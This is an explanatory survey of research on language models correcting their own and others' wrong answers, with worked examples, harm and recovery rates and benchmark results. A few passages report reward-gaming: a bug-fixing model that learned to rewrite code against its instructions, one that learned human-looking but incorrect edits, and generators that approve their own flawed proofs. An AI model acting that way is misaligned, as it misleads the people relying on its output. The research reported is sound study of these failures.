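# Generating corrective responses to incorrect outputs of language models

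## What is a corrective response, and what parts produce it?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and some of what it writes is wrong. A corrective response is written because an earlier answer is wrong, and it identifies, rebuts or replaces the error. For example, a user who tells a chatbot that its arithmetic is wrong has written a corrective response. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sorts the errors that researchers try to correct into four types: invented facts and sources, conclusions that do not follow from the reasoning given for them, toxic or harmful content, and faulty code. Researchers also build systems that write corrective responses automatically. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several that check and repair proofs of research-level theorems.

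As a small example of the parts, suppose someone asks a model how many days February 1900 had, and the model answers 29 because 1900 is divisible by 4. The right answer is 28. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1700, 1800 and 1900 were not. The model's premise is true and it applied a real rule, but it left out the exception for century years.

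### The forms a correction can take

| Form | What it might contain for February 1900 |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Incorrect", or a score of 0 |
| Critique | "The reasoning applies the divisible-by-4 rule and omits the exception for century years." |
| Edited answer | The original sentence, with 29 changed to 28 and the reason repaired |
| Fresh answer | A new answer to the question, which reuses nothing from the old one |
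| Rebuttal | "February 1900 did not have 29 days, as the earlier answer stated. It is easy to think so, because..." |

A bare verdict carries very little information, though how little depends on the question. February has either 28 or 29 days, so if one answer is incorrect, the other must be right. Knowing only that a ten-page proof is incorrect gives a model almost no help in fixing it, so a critique, a statement in words of what is wrong, becomes useful. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) measured how much critiques help. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revised its solutions to hard mathematics problems over as many as 20 rounds. Each verdict came from the answer key, so it was always right, and only the accompanying words varied. In the baseline, the words were a stock sentence ("Your solution appears to be incorrect."). Critiques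 from the untrained model raised the share of problems solved by about 5 percentage points over that baseline, and critiques from a model trained to write them added about 3 more. Working alone, the model had solved these problems less than a fifth of the time, so the gain is substantial.

When the answer is a program or a long report rather than a single number, it matters whether the model edits it or writes a fresh one. A fresh answer discards everything that was right, and the reader has to check it all again. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs in short Python programs. The model was prompted to correct the code and not to rewrite it from scratch, but training rewarded only fixes that passed the tests, and the model learned to rewrite the code anyway. A second model, trained to imitate human fixes, made small edits that were less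 reliably correct.

A rebuttal, by contrast, addresses a reader who has already seen the error and may believe it. Replacing 29 with 28 without explanation would leave that reader with two conflicting answers and no reason to prefer the second. The reader may also have other reasons to believe the wrong answer. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that Excel copied the assumption from an older spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, so that the two could share a system of dates. A good rebuttal would mention this, and would probably also explain why 1900 was not a leap year. A leap day every four years makes the average year 365.25 days, which is 0.0078 days longer than the cycle of the seasons. The difference adds up to about three quarters of a day per century, and the Gregorian calendar removes most of it by dropping three leap days every 400 years.

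### Generator, discriminator, critic and corrector

Four components produce a corrective response, though few systems keep all four separate. The generator produces the original answer. The discriminator, which many papers call a verifier, judges whether that answer is right and returns either an accept or reject verdict or a score. The critic writes a critique of the answer. The corrector, which some papers call a reviser or refiner, writes a new answer using the old one and any feedback.

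Pan and colleagues compare the language model to a patient, the critic to a doctor and the correction to treatment. They also write each part as a function. The generator maps a question to an answer. The critic maps a question and an answer to feedback, which may be a number or text, so their "critic" includes the discriminator. The corrector maps a question, an answer and feedback to a new answer. Some systems skip the critic and rewrite an answer without first producing explicit feedback, which *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls "direct refinement".

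Current systems divide the roles in different ways. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics, as having a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Rethlas, one of the systems Liu describes, has two agents. One writes and rewrites the proof, and the other returns a report with a summary, lists of critical errors and gaps, and hints for repair. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a single final model both writes and checks proofs.

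One model can therefore play every role with the same weights, since only the prompt changes. In the February 1900 example, the first prompt would contain only the question. The second would add the answer 29 and an instruction to judge it and explain any fault. The third would add the critique and ask for a revision.

The contents of the prompt affect how well a model judges a proof. Rethlas gives its verifier a fresh context for every submission, containing the written proof and its references but nothing about how the generator arrived at it. Liu likens this to refereeing in mathematics, where people do not judge their own proofs, and reports that self-checking suppresses errors "only mildly". In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem before they trained their model to assess itself. When they asked the generator to write a proof and evaluate it in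 the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws.

### The loop

Most of these systems repeat the same few steps. In the notation of Wu and Raghunathan, $x$ is the question, $G$ the generator and $V$ the verifier, and the symbol $\sim$ means "sampled from". The generator first produces an answer:

$$y_0 \sim G(\cdot \mid x)$$

In each round $r = 1, 2, \dots$ the verifier examines the latest answer and returns a verdict $v_r$ with feedback $f_r$:

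$$(v_r, f_r) \sim V(\cdot \mid x, y_{r-1}), \qquad v_r \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

If the verdict is reject, the generator, now acting as corrector, writes a revision:

$$y_r \sim G(\cdot \mid x, y_{r-1}, f_r)$$

The loop stops at the first acceptance or after $R$ rounds.

For February 1900, $y_0$ is 29. The verifier rejects this with the comment that 1900 is a century year and not divisible by 400. The revision $y_1$ is 28, which the verifier accepts in round 2, and the loop ends. With $R = 1$, the loop would have ended before the verifier checked the correct answer.

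The loop can also go wrong in two ways. If the verifier accepts 29 in round 1, the loop stops and the error remains. If the generator answers 28, which is correct, and the verifier rejects it, the revision might well be 29. A fair evaluation of a corrector therefore needs both its recovery rate (the share of initially wrong answers it corrects) and its harm rate (the share of initially right answers it makes wrong).

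How reliably a system accepts correct answers depends on its verifier. Wu and Raghunathan found that an untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while the accuracy of the answers stagnated. Designers respond with stricter stopping rules. Rethlas requires a report with no critical errors or gaps. In their most compute-intensive experiments, Shao and colleagues revised each proof until it passed all 64 separate checks or reached the limit of 16 rounds.

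*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) presents FactCorrector, a system for correcting long factual answers. The system splits an answer into atomic claims (short statements of one fact each), looks up evidence for each claim, and sends the false and unverified claims to the corrector with the evidence against them. It repeats this process until the share of supported claims reaches a threshold or a revision fails to raise that share. In the second case, it keeps the earlier version, which protects the reader from a revision that makes the answer worse, at least by the system's own measure.

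### Where the feedback comes from

The notation does not specify what information $V$ has. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new information from outside. External feedback provides such information, which can come from retrieved documents, test results, a proof checker's report or a person. For the February question, intrinsic self-correction would involve just asking the model to check its answer. That could work, since the century rule is common knowledge and the model may have learned it without applying it the first time. With external feedback, the prompt might include the Naval Observatory's page.

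*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes the two because an improvement that depends on outside feedback does not show that the model can recognise its own mistakes. A model that outputs 28 after reading the rule has shown that it can use a rule it is given, which is a useful but different ability.

The boundary between intrinsic and external correction is not always clear. Pan and colleagues count feedback from a separately trained model as external. Kamoi and colleagues call correction "intrinsic" only when the same model, with the same information, both answers and corrects, and they treat correction by a different model as its own category. A second model without tools is hard to classify because it may have learned a fact that the first one lacks, but it has not looked anything up. Kamoi and colleagues also set aside experiments in which the system consulted an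 answer key that real users would not have, for instance to decide when to stop correcting.

External feedback can be wrong too. A checker that used Excel's calendar would wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year and accept the model's incorrect answer. Testing the checker on other century years would not reveal the error because Excel handles those correctly, according to Microsoft.

### Before, during and after the answer

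Researchers call the loop above post-hoc correction because it works on finished answers. Pan and colleagues distinguish it from correction at two earlier stages, training and generation, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues still use this division in 2026. Training-time correction changes the model itself so that it answers later questions about century years correctly. This requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. Generation-time correction acts while the model is still writing. For example, a critic could flag the step "1900 is divisible by 4, so it was a leap year" before the model reached the number 29.

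Pan and colleagues also count sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one as generation-time correction. Kamoi and colleagues disagree because this doesn't refine any answer. Their usage seems better, since if every sampled answer is 29, choosing among them cannot produce the correct answer, 28, but a critique could.

Much of the training in this field is reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are given scores, called rewards, and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely. Training a generator on the February question means sampling a batch of answers, giving each a reward of 1 if it matches 28 and 0 otherwise, and adjusting the weights to make the rewarded answers more probable. When a program can compute the reward, as it can here, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The same method trains discriminators. In *Learning to Self-Verify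 Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model receives a question with a candidate answer and is rewarded for correctly judging whether the answer is right. Proofs have no final number to compare, so Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to grade each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and used the grade as the generator's reward.

### Two meanings of "discriminator"

Readers who know the word from image generation will have met it in another sense. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the training data and not from the generator. They compared the two to counterfeiters and police. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

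$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the probabilities of the sample $x$ under the real data and under the generator. If the generator matches the data perfectly, the two are equal and $D^*$ is ½ everywhere, because nothing is left to tell apart.

Unlike a GAN-style discriminator, which judges whether text is real or generated, a discriminator of correctness should accept every answer from a generator that never errs. The two kinds can also disagree about a single sentence. If a person wrote on a web page that February 1900 had 29 days, a GAN-style discriminator should class that false sentence as real, and it should class a stilted but true machine-written sentence as generated. Work on correction mostly uses "discriminator" or "verifier" in the sense of correctness, as *The Consensus Game* (2023) does for a component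 that labels candidate answers correct or incorrect.

Damani and colleagues combined both kinds of judge in one system. Unit tests checked whether a bug fix worked, while a GAN-style discriminator estimated whether a human had written it. The model trained on the discriminator's signal alone made small, human-looking edits but did not become more accurate, apparently because it is much easier to learn to make a fix look human than to make it correct. When the reward combined both signals, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed close to human size.

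Other designs deliberately blur the line between recognizing who wrote an answer and judging whether it is correct. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to tell expert answers from the model's own, for tasks where no program can check correctness. The hope is that, for a good enough critic, being expert-like and being correct are nearly equivalent. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text good and all model text bad encourages the critic to pick up on style. Part of its remedy is to insert errors into expert solutions and label those bad too. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rewards one discriminator both for telling reference reasoning from generated reasoning and for judgments that match whether the final answer was right.

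The confusion can also come from the training labels. In *Can machines reason non-verbally?*, Saeed, Tse and colleagues (2026) train a verifier for medical images by labelling experts' outlines of tumours as correct and the generator's outlines as incorrect. They then read the verifier's score as a likelihood of correctness. The labels are mostly accurate while the generator is poor, but as it improves, more good outlines are labelled as incorrect.

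## How can one tell whether a correction made things better?

The obvious way to test a corrector is to compare accuracy before and after revision. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review its own answers to 200 grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It had 191 right before the review and 183 after.

The review did more harm than good, but these totals don't show whether GPT-4 fixed any of its errors. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates that, because only nine answers were wrong at first, GPT-4 may have fixed none of them and spoiled eight right answers, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17. A review that fixes nothing is worthless, but one that fixes every error could be very useful if something kept it from changing right answers. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of what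 happened to each answer.

### The four outcomes of a revision

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Stays right | Harm |
| **Wrong before** | Recovery | Stays wrong |

In symbols, the harm rate $H$ and the recovery rate $R$ are:

$$H = \frac{\text{right} \to \text{wrong}}{\text{all initially right}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{wrong} \to \text{right}}{\text{all initially wrong}}$$

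Zhang (2026) uses the same definitions to compare 29 models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*

The two rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not give the change in accuracy. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers is right at first. The remaining $1-a$ are wrong, and revision fixes a share $R$ of those, which adds $(1-a)R$ to the accuracy. It also spoils a share $H$ of the right answers, which takes away $aH$. The change in accuracy is therefore

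$$\Delta = (1-a)R - aH$$

Setting $\Delta$ to zero and solving for $a$ gives the break-even accuracy:

$$a^* = \frac{R}{R+H}$$

Below $a^*$ revision helps on balance, and above it revision hurts. For example, take a corrector with $R = 40\%$ and $H = 5\%$, and give it 1,000 answers:

| Initial accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160 of 400 | 30 of 600 | +130 answers, or +13 points |
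| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | −5 answers, or −0.5 points |

The break-even accuracy is 0.40/0.45, or about 89%.

### Why good models are harder to improve

The corrector in this example is eight times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it still lowers the score of a model that starts at 90%, because such a model has nine right answers for every wrong one. Reitich points out that this ratio is 3 to 1 at 75% accuracy and 19 to 1 at 95%. At 95%, a corrector that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers the score even if it fixes every error.

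Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method they tested was Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), in which the model writes questions that test its answer, answers them and then revises. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Claude fixed 31.6% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.1% of its right ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, both rates were better, at 52.1% and 6.7%. But Claude's initial accuracy was 32% on GPQA and 88% on HotpotQA, so the formula gives a gain of about 19 points on GPQA and about 0.2 on HotpotQA.

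Better models may also make errors that are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then asked each model to check the answers it had gotten wrong. GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the problems and fixed 45 of its 168 errors (27%), while DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% and fixed 5 of its 30 (17%). Li's explanation is that weaker models mostly make arithmetic mistakes, which they can catch by rechecking, while stronger models more often misread the problem. That seems plausible, but 30 errors are too few to rule out chance, and the models themselves classified the errors.

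It might seem that repeating the revision would help. If both rates stay constant, the accuracy after round $t+1$ is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t(1-H) + (1-a_t)R$$

and it settles at $R/(R+H)$ wherever it began. The example corrector would take a model from 60% to 73%, then 80%, then 84%, and eventually to 89%. It would take a model that starts at 90% down to the same 89%. Only when $H$ is zero does accuracy approach 100%. In that case, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives, accuracy after $t$ rounds is $1-(1-R)^t(1-a_0)$. The same work tested this by forcing right answers to stay right, and accuracy rose above the ceiling that had applied before.

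In practice, recovery and harm rates are not fixed properties of a model. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material from another model, Mistral, it broke 100. A published rate therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt and set of questions.

Counting how often a model corrects itself doesn't show how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods with high self-correction rates ended with lower accuracy than methods that corrected more selectively.

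### Scoring long answers

A long answer is rarely just right or wrong. A biography might contain 20 facts, five of them false, and a revision might fix two of the errors, delete a third and introduce a new one. Evaluators therefore split the answer into atomic claims and check each one against evidence. If $S$ claims have support and $N$ do not, factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

This is the share of supported claims that FactCorrector, the system described earlier, tries to raise. The trouble with using it alone is that a corrector can raise it by deleting anything doubtful. Recall up to $K$ claims guards against this. It compares the number of supported claims with the number $K$ that a reader would want, and gives no credit beyond $K$:

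$$\text{Rec}_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

F1@K, which Wei, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the harmonic mean of the two. It is low if either one is low, and zero if no claim has support:

$$\text{F1@}K = \frac{2 \cdot P \cdot \text{Rec}_K}{P + \text{Rec}_K}$$

With $K = 20$, four versions of the biography would score as follows:

| Version | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall up to 20 | F1@20 |
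|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Deletes the five false claims | 15 | 0 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| Keeps only five safe claims | 5 | 0 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Replaces the false claims with true ones | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Precision is the same for all three revisions, even though one of them removed ten true claims. F1@20 gives them different scores. Deleting the five false claims still improves the score, which seems right because the reader loses no true claims.

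The score depends on $K$, which the evaluator has to choose. With $K = 5$, the version with five safe claims would score 100%. Recall up to $K$ also weights all true claims equally, so a biography that omits why its subject was famous can score as well as one that includes it. An evaluator who cares about this can apply the harm rate to individual claims, counting each true claim that the revision deletes or falsifies.

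### Scoring critiques

When a correction fails, the critic may have missed the error, or the corrector may have been unable to fix it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates these possibilities for systems that revise only the claims they flag. The recovery rate is then the probability of flagging a wrong claim times the probability of repairing it once flagged. The harm rate is the probability of flagging a right claim by mistake times the probability that the revision then breaks it. The example corrector's 40% and 5% could arise like this:

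$$R = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40, \qquad H = 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

A better detector could raise $R$ to 50% at most, because the corrector repairs only half of the errors it receives. If an error concerns an obscure fact that the model never learned, the corrector has almost no chance of repairing it without a reference, so flagging more errors of this kind barely raises $R$.

Locating an error is a separate ability from detecting one, since a critic may notice that a proof is wrong without knowing which step fails. Li measured detection and repair separately and found that the model that detected far more of its errors did not fix more of them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, recognised 10% and fixed 29%. Claude 3 Haiku probably fixed more than it recognised because the correction prompt made it work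 through the problem again, whether or not it would have judged its first attempt wrong. Both models fixed fewer solutions, 15% and 13% respectively, when told which step they had themselves picked out as faulty. They may often have picked the wrong step, but Li did not measure how accurately they located errors.

Li's detection figures come from a test that included only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. A fair test also has to include correct solutions and measure how many of them the model rejects.

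Even a critic that passes such a test may give bad reasons. In the February 1900 example, a critic could reject the answer 29 "because 1900 is not divisible by 4". The verdict is right but the reason is false, since 1900 is 4 times 475. A verdict has only two possible values, so a critic can easily reach the right one through faulty reasoning, and a scorer that compares verdicts with an answer key will give it full marks. The false reason does little harm here, because rejecting 29 leaves only 28. In a long proof, however, it might lead the corrector to rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

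Evaluators can catch invented faults by planting errors in known places and checking whether the critic finds them. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) built 360 short pieces of reasoning with one planted error each, plus 80 without errors, for *CyberCorrect*. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' VELI5 dataset contains long answers with planted factual errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make naturally. For natural errors, some systems use meta-verification, a further check of whether the faults in a critique exist and justify its verdict.

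### CorrectBench and RefineBench

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare many models and correction methods on the same questions. Tie and colleagues' benchmark, CorrectBench, covers everyday and scientific knowledge, mathematics and code, with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. They applied eleven correction methods, some intrinsic, some with external tools and some that required training. CoVe is one of the intrinsic methods. RARR, an external one, searches the web for evidence about an answer and edits the answer to fit. Averaged over models, the results for these two were:

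| Dataset | Initial accuracy | Change with CoVe | Change with RARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science) | 18.6% | +18.9 | +18.3 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 61.2% | +9.9 | +5.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 72.7% | +4.3 | +4.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.1% | +4.2 | +7.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.0% | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 80.8% | +2.3 | +4.7 |
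| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 86.5% | +5.8 | +2.5 |

The gains were largest where initial accuracy was lowest, as one would expect from the formula. Other methods did much worse. Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its mistakes and tries again, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.8 points without tools and raised it by 3.4 with them. The average gains that Tie and colleagues report, such as 12.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on MATH, appear to leave out the version without tools. Including it lowers them to 11.0 and 2.9.

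The GPQA result also needs caution because the models started below 19%, while guessing would score about 25% on GPQA's usual four-option questions. Some of the models may have known the answer but written it in a form that the grader could not read. A revision that only fixed the format would then count as a recovery. For this reason, *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits changes in accuracy into a part due to content and a part due to format.

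*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Each model had up to four more turns to improve its first answer.

| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
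|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

In self-refinement, the models had to work out what to improve on their own, and almost none of them gained more than two points. In guided refinement, they received the criteria that their last answer had failed, and most of the larger ones improved greatly. Lee and colleagues also tested a version in between, where the model received the whole checklist but no indication of which items it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% in that version. So the models could usually make the improvements once they had the grading criteria.

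The guided scores show how well a corrector can do with a nearly perfect critic, which doesn't exist outside the benchmark. Most of the checklists come from reference answers, so a list of failed items reveals part of the reference answer. The models tested are no longer the newest, and today's best may refine their own answers better.

Intrinsic correction looks useful on CorrectBench but nearly worthless on RefineBench, probably partly because of how they are scored. A RefineBench revision that fixes three of four failed criteria gets no credit, while most CorrectBench questions have a single short answer. The prompts also differ. CoVe gives the model a definite procedure for finding errors, while RefineBench leaves the model to find them without one.

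### Common faults of evaluation

Some early experiments checked each answer against the answer key and revised only the wrong ones. Correct answers are then never revised, so $H$ is zero and the change in accuracy is $(1-a)R$, which cannot be negative. When Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide whether to change its answer, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

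The gain from using the answer key would be unimpressive even if the key were available. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, a random guess among the other four is right a quarter of the time. If that fails, a guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time. Two rounds of guessing would fix half the errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%, almost as high as the model's 89.7%.

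If the first prompt leaves out part of the task and the correction prompt includes it, the correction will appear to fix errors. One experiment with Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, asked for text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them. Revision raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to include all the concepts to the first prompt, and coverage was 81.8% without revision. Revising these answers with Self-Refine lowered coverage to 75.1%.

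Kamoi and colleagues extend this point to tools. RARR searches the web when it corrects an answer, but the model that writes the first answer cannot. RARR's gains on CorrectBench may therefore show only that searching helps, and a model that searched before answering might do as well. Kamoi and colleagues accept such comparisons as evidence about the quality of the final answer, but not as evidence that correction can improve on the best first answer a system could have given.

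Revision takes extra computation, which can raise accuracy even if the model never looks back at its answer, so a fair test compares revision with sampling extra answers. The simplest way to use extra samples is majority voting, which samples several answers independently and keeps the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per question, debate solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems and voting solved 88.2%.

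*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made the comparison stricter by counting every token each method generated, including critiques, and allowing voting the same number of tokens. The study covered seven methods and small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse. Self-Refine was still 4 to 6 points behind voting with the largest model.

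Mirzaei also had each model sample eight solutions and pick the best, then compared its choice with the most common of the eight answers. The most common answer beat the model's choice by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models. For the largest, the gap was only 1 or 2 points, which could be chance, so these results may not hold for much larger models. *CoRefine* (2026) reports the opposite result for a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On one set of competition problems, this method beat a vote over 20 samples by 11.7 points while using nearly the same number of tokens. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, so it has no obvious equivalent for proofs or essays.

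A judge that uses the same model as the corrector may miss the corrector's mistakes. A model that has learned that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year will say that February 1900 had 29 days, and will mark that answer as right when it acts as the judge. Both benchmarks above run this risk to some extent. GPT-4.1 grades RefineBench, helped write its checklists, and is one of the models tested. CorrectBench uses GPT-4o as a judge and also tests it. Human checks reduce the risk. Experts approved 96% of the RefineBench criteria they reviewed, but that figure does not measure how accurately GPT-4.1 applies them.

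CyberCorrect is evaluated partly with the same score that guides its revisions. GPT-4 wrote the test problems, and the main system also uses GPT-4 to answer them, find errors and revise. The system scores how severe the errors in each version seem, and returns to the earlier version if the score rises by more than 0.1. Wu and colleagues report an "overshoot rate", the share of tasks in which this score rose by more than 0.1, of 8.2% for their system and 13.9% for CoVe. This rate leaves out revisions that spoil a right answer if the detector misses the new error. Their accuracy figures, which rise from 58.4% without correction to 79.8% with it, are more informative because two people checked the problems' answers. The system also did better than the rival methods when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 on public datasets.

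## Can a model correct itself when it is given no new information?

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a language model could improve its answers just by rereading them, a process called intrinsic self-correction. Huang and colleagues questioned this, asking why a model that can find and fix its own mistake doesn't give the right answer in the first place.

A model might be able to correct itself without new information because judging an answer can be easier than producing it. Most people can check that 89 times 97 makes 8,633 in under a minute, but finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes much longer. If the same were true of a model's answers, the model could catch many of its own errors without documents, tests or an answer key. Most early experiments gave evidence against this idea, but some later systems do improve their own answers substantially.

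### The early tests

Huang and colleagues used three prompts. The first asked the question, the second asked the model to review its answer, and the third asked it to answer again in light of the review. They then repeated the review once. GPT-4's loss on grade-school mathematics was no exception: all four models they tested finished below their starting accuracy on every benchmark. These are the results for GSM8K:

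| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some of these losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4-Turbo answered 200 questions, so its final loss of 1.5 points amounts to three questions. Llama-2's loss of 25 points is too large to dismiss. The wording of the review prompt made a large difference to Llama-2, whose accuracy was still 58.0% after one review when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. But none of the three wordings that Huang and colleagues tried improved the accuracy of either Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo.

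When GPT-3.5 reviews its own answers, it can correct a real mistake or report one that doesn't exist. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18, then noticed the error on review and corrected the answer to $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, yogurts are sold at four for $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but on review it said it had made a mistake in the calculation. The review prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which assumes that there are some.

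GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They suggested that a review might do harm because, if the first prompt is good, the first answer is already the model's best attempt, and the instruction to review it adds text that can lead the model away from it without helping to solve the problem. They limited their conclusion to reasoning, since a model may well be able to detect rude or unsafe replies.

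Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested more directly the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. They sampled several answers to each question from a model, then asked it to pick the best. If the assumption holds, the model's pick should be right more often than an answer drawn at random from the same set. They tested 14 models on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. The picks were reliably better than random draws in only two cases, both on trivia, and by only 2 or 3 points. Some models did worse than chance. For the chat version of LLaMA-2 70B, a random draw would have scored 42.5% on GSM8K, while the model's own picks scored 36.6%. The scoring may explain part of such losses, because a reply that named no answer counted as picking the worst one, though this usually happened less than 5% of the time.

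The test leaves strong models little room to improve on a random pick. If the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every pick scores the same, so only questions with mixed samples can show any skill. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo would have scored 93.6% by picking at random, and its own choices added 0.7 points. The strongest models did slightly better than random picking on nearly every task, but by margins that could be due to chance.

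Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong candidates easier to spot. For the trivia questions, they replaced each wrong answer with the right answer to some other question, and the models' picks became much better than random. So the models could follow the instructions and reject a bad answer, but they had trouble when they had written it themselves. This is not surprising, since the wrong answers a model writes tend to be ones it rates as plausible.

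For some tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies several tasks where models judge better than they write. In one, the model must write an email with at least ten placeholders, such as "[name]". It assigns a high probability to a short email with only a few, but when asked to check that email, it correctly classifies it as breaking the instruction. Counting placeholders is separate from writing the email, and simpler. Judging an answer to a trivia question, by contrast, requires knowing the same fact as answering it.

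### Errors a model could catch but doesn't

A model that says February 1900 had 29 days may never have learned the exception for century years, or it may know the exception but have failed to apply it. Reviewing its answer without outside help can be expected to work only in the second case.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two cases by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a false statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the false statement stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user evidently knows better, so if it lets the same error stand in its own text, missing knowledge is not the reason. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of problems on which the model still reaches the right answer in the two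 versions, Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, and 20% of the time when it is its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, on problems ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

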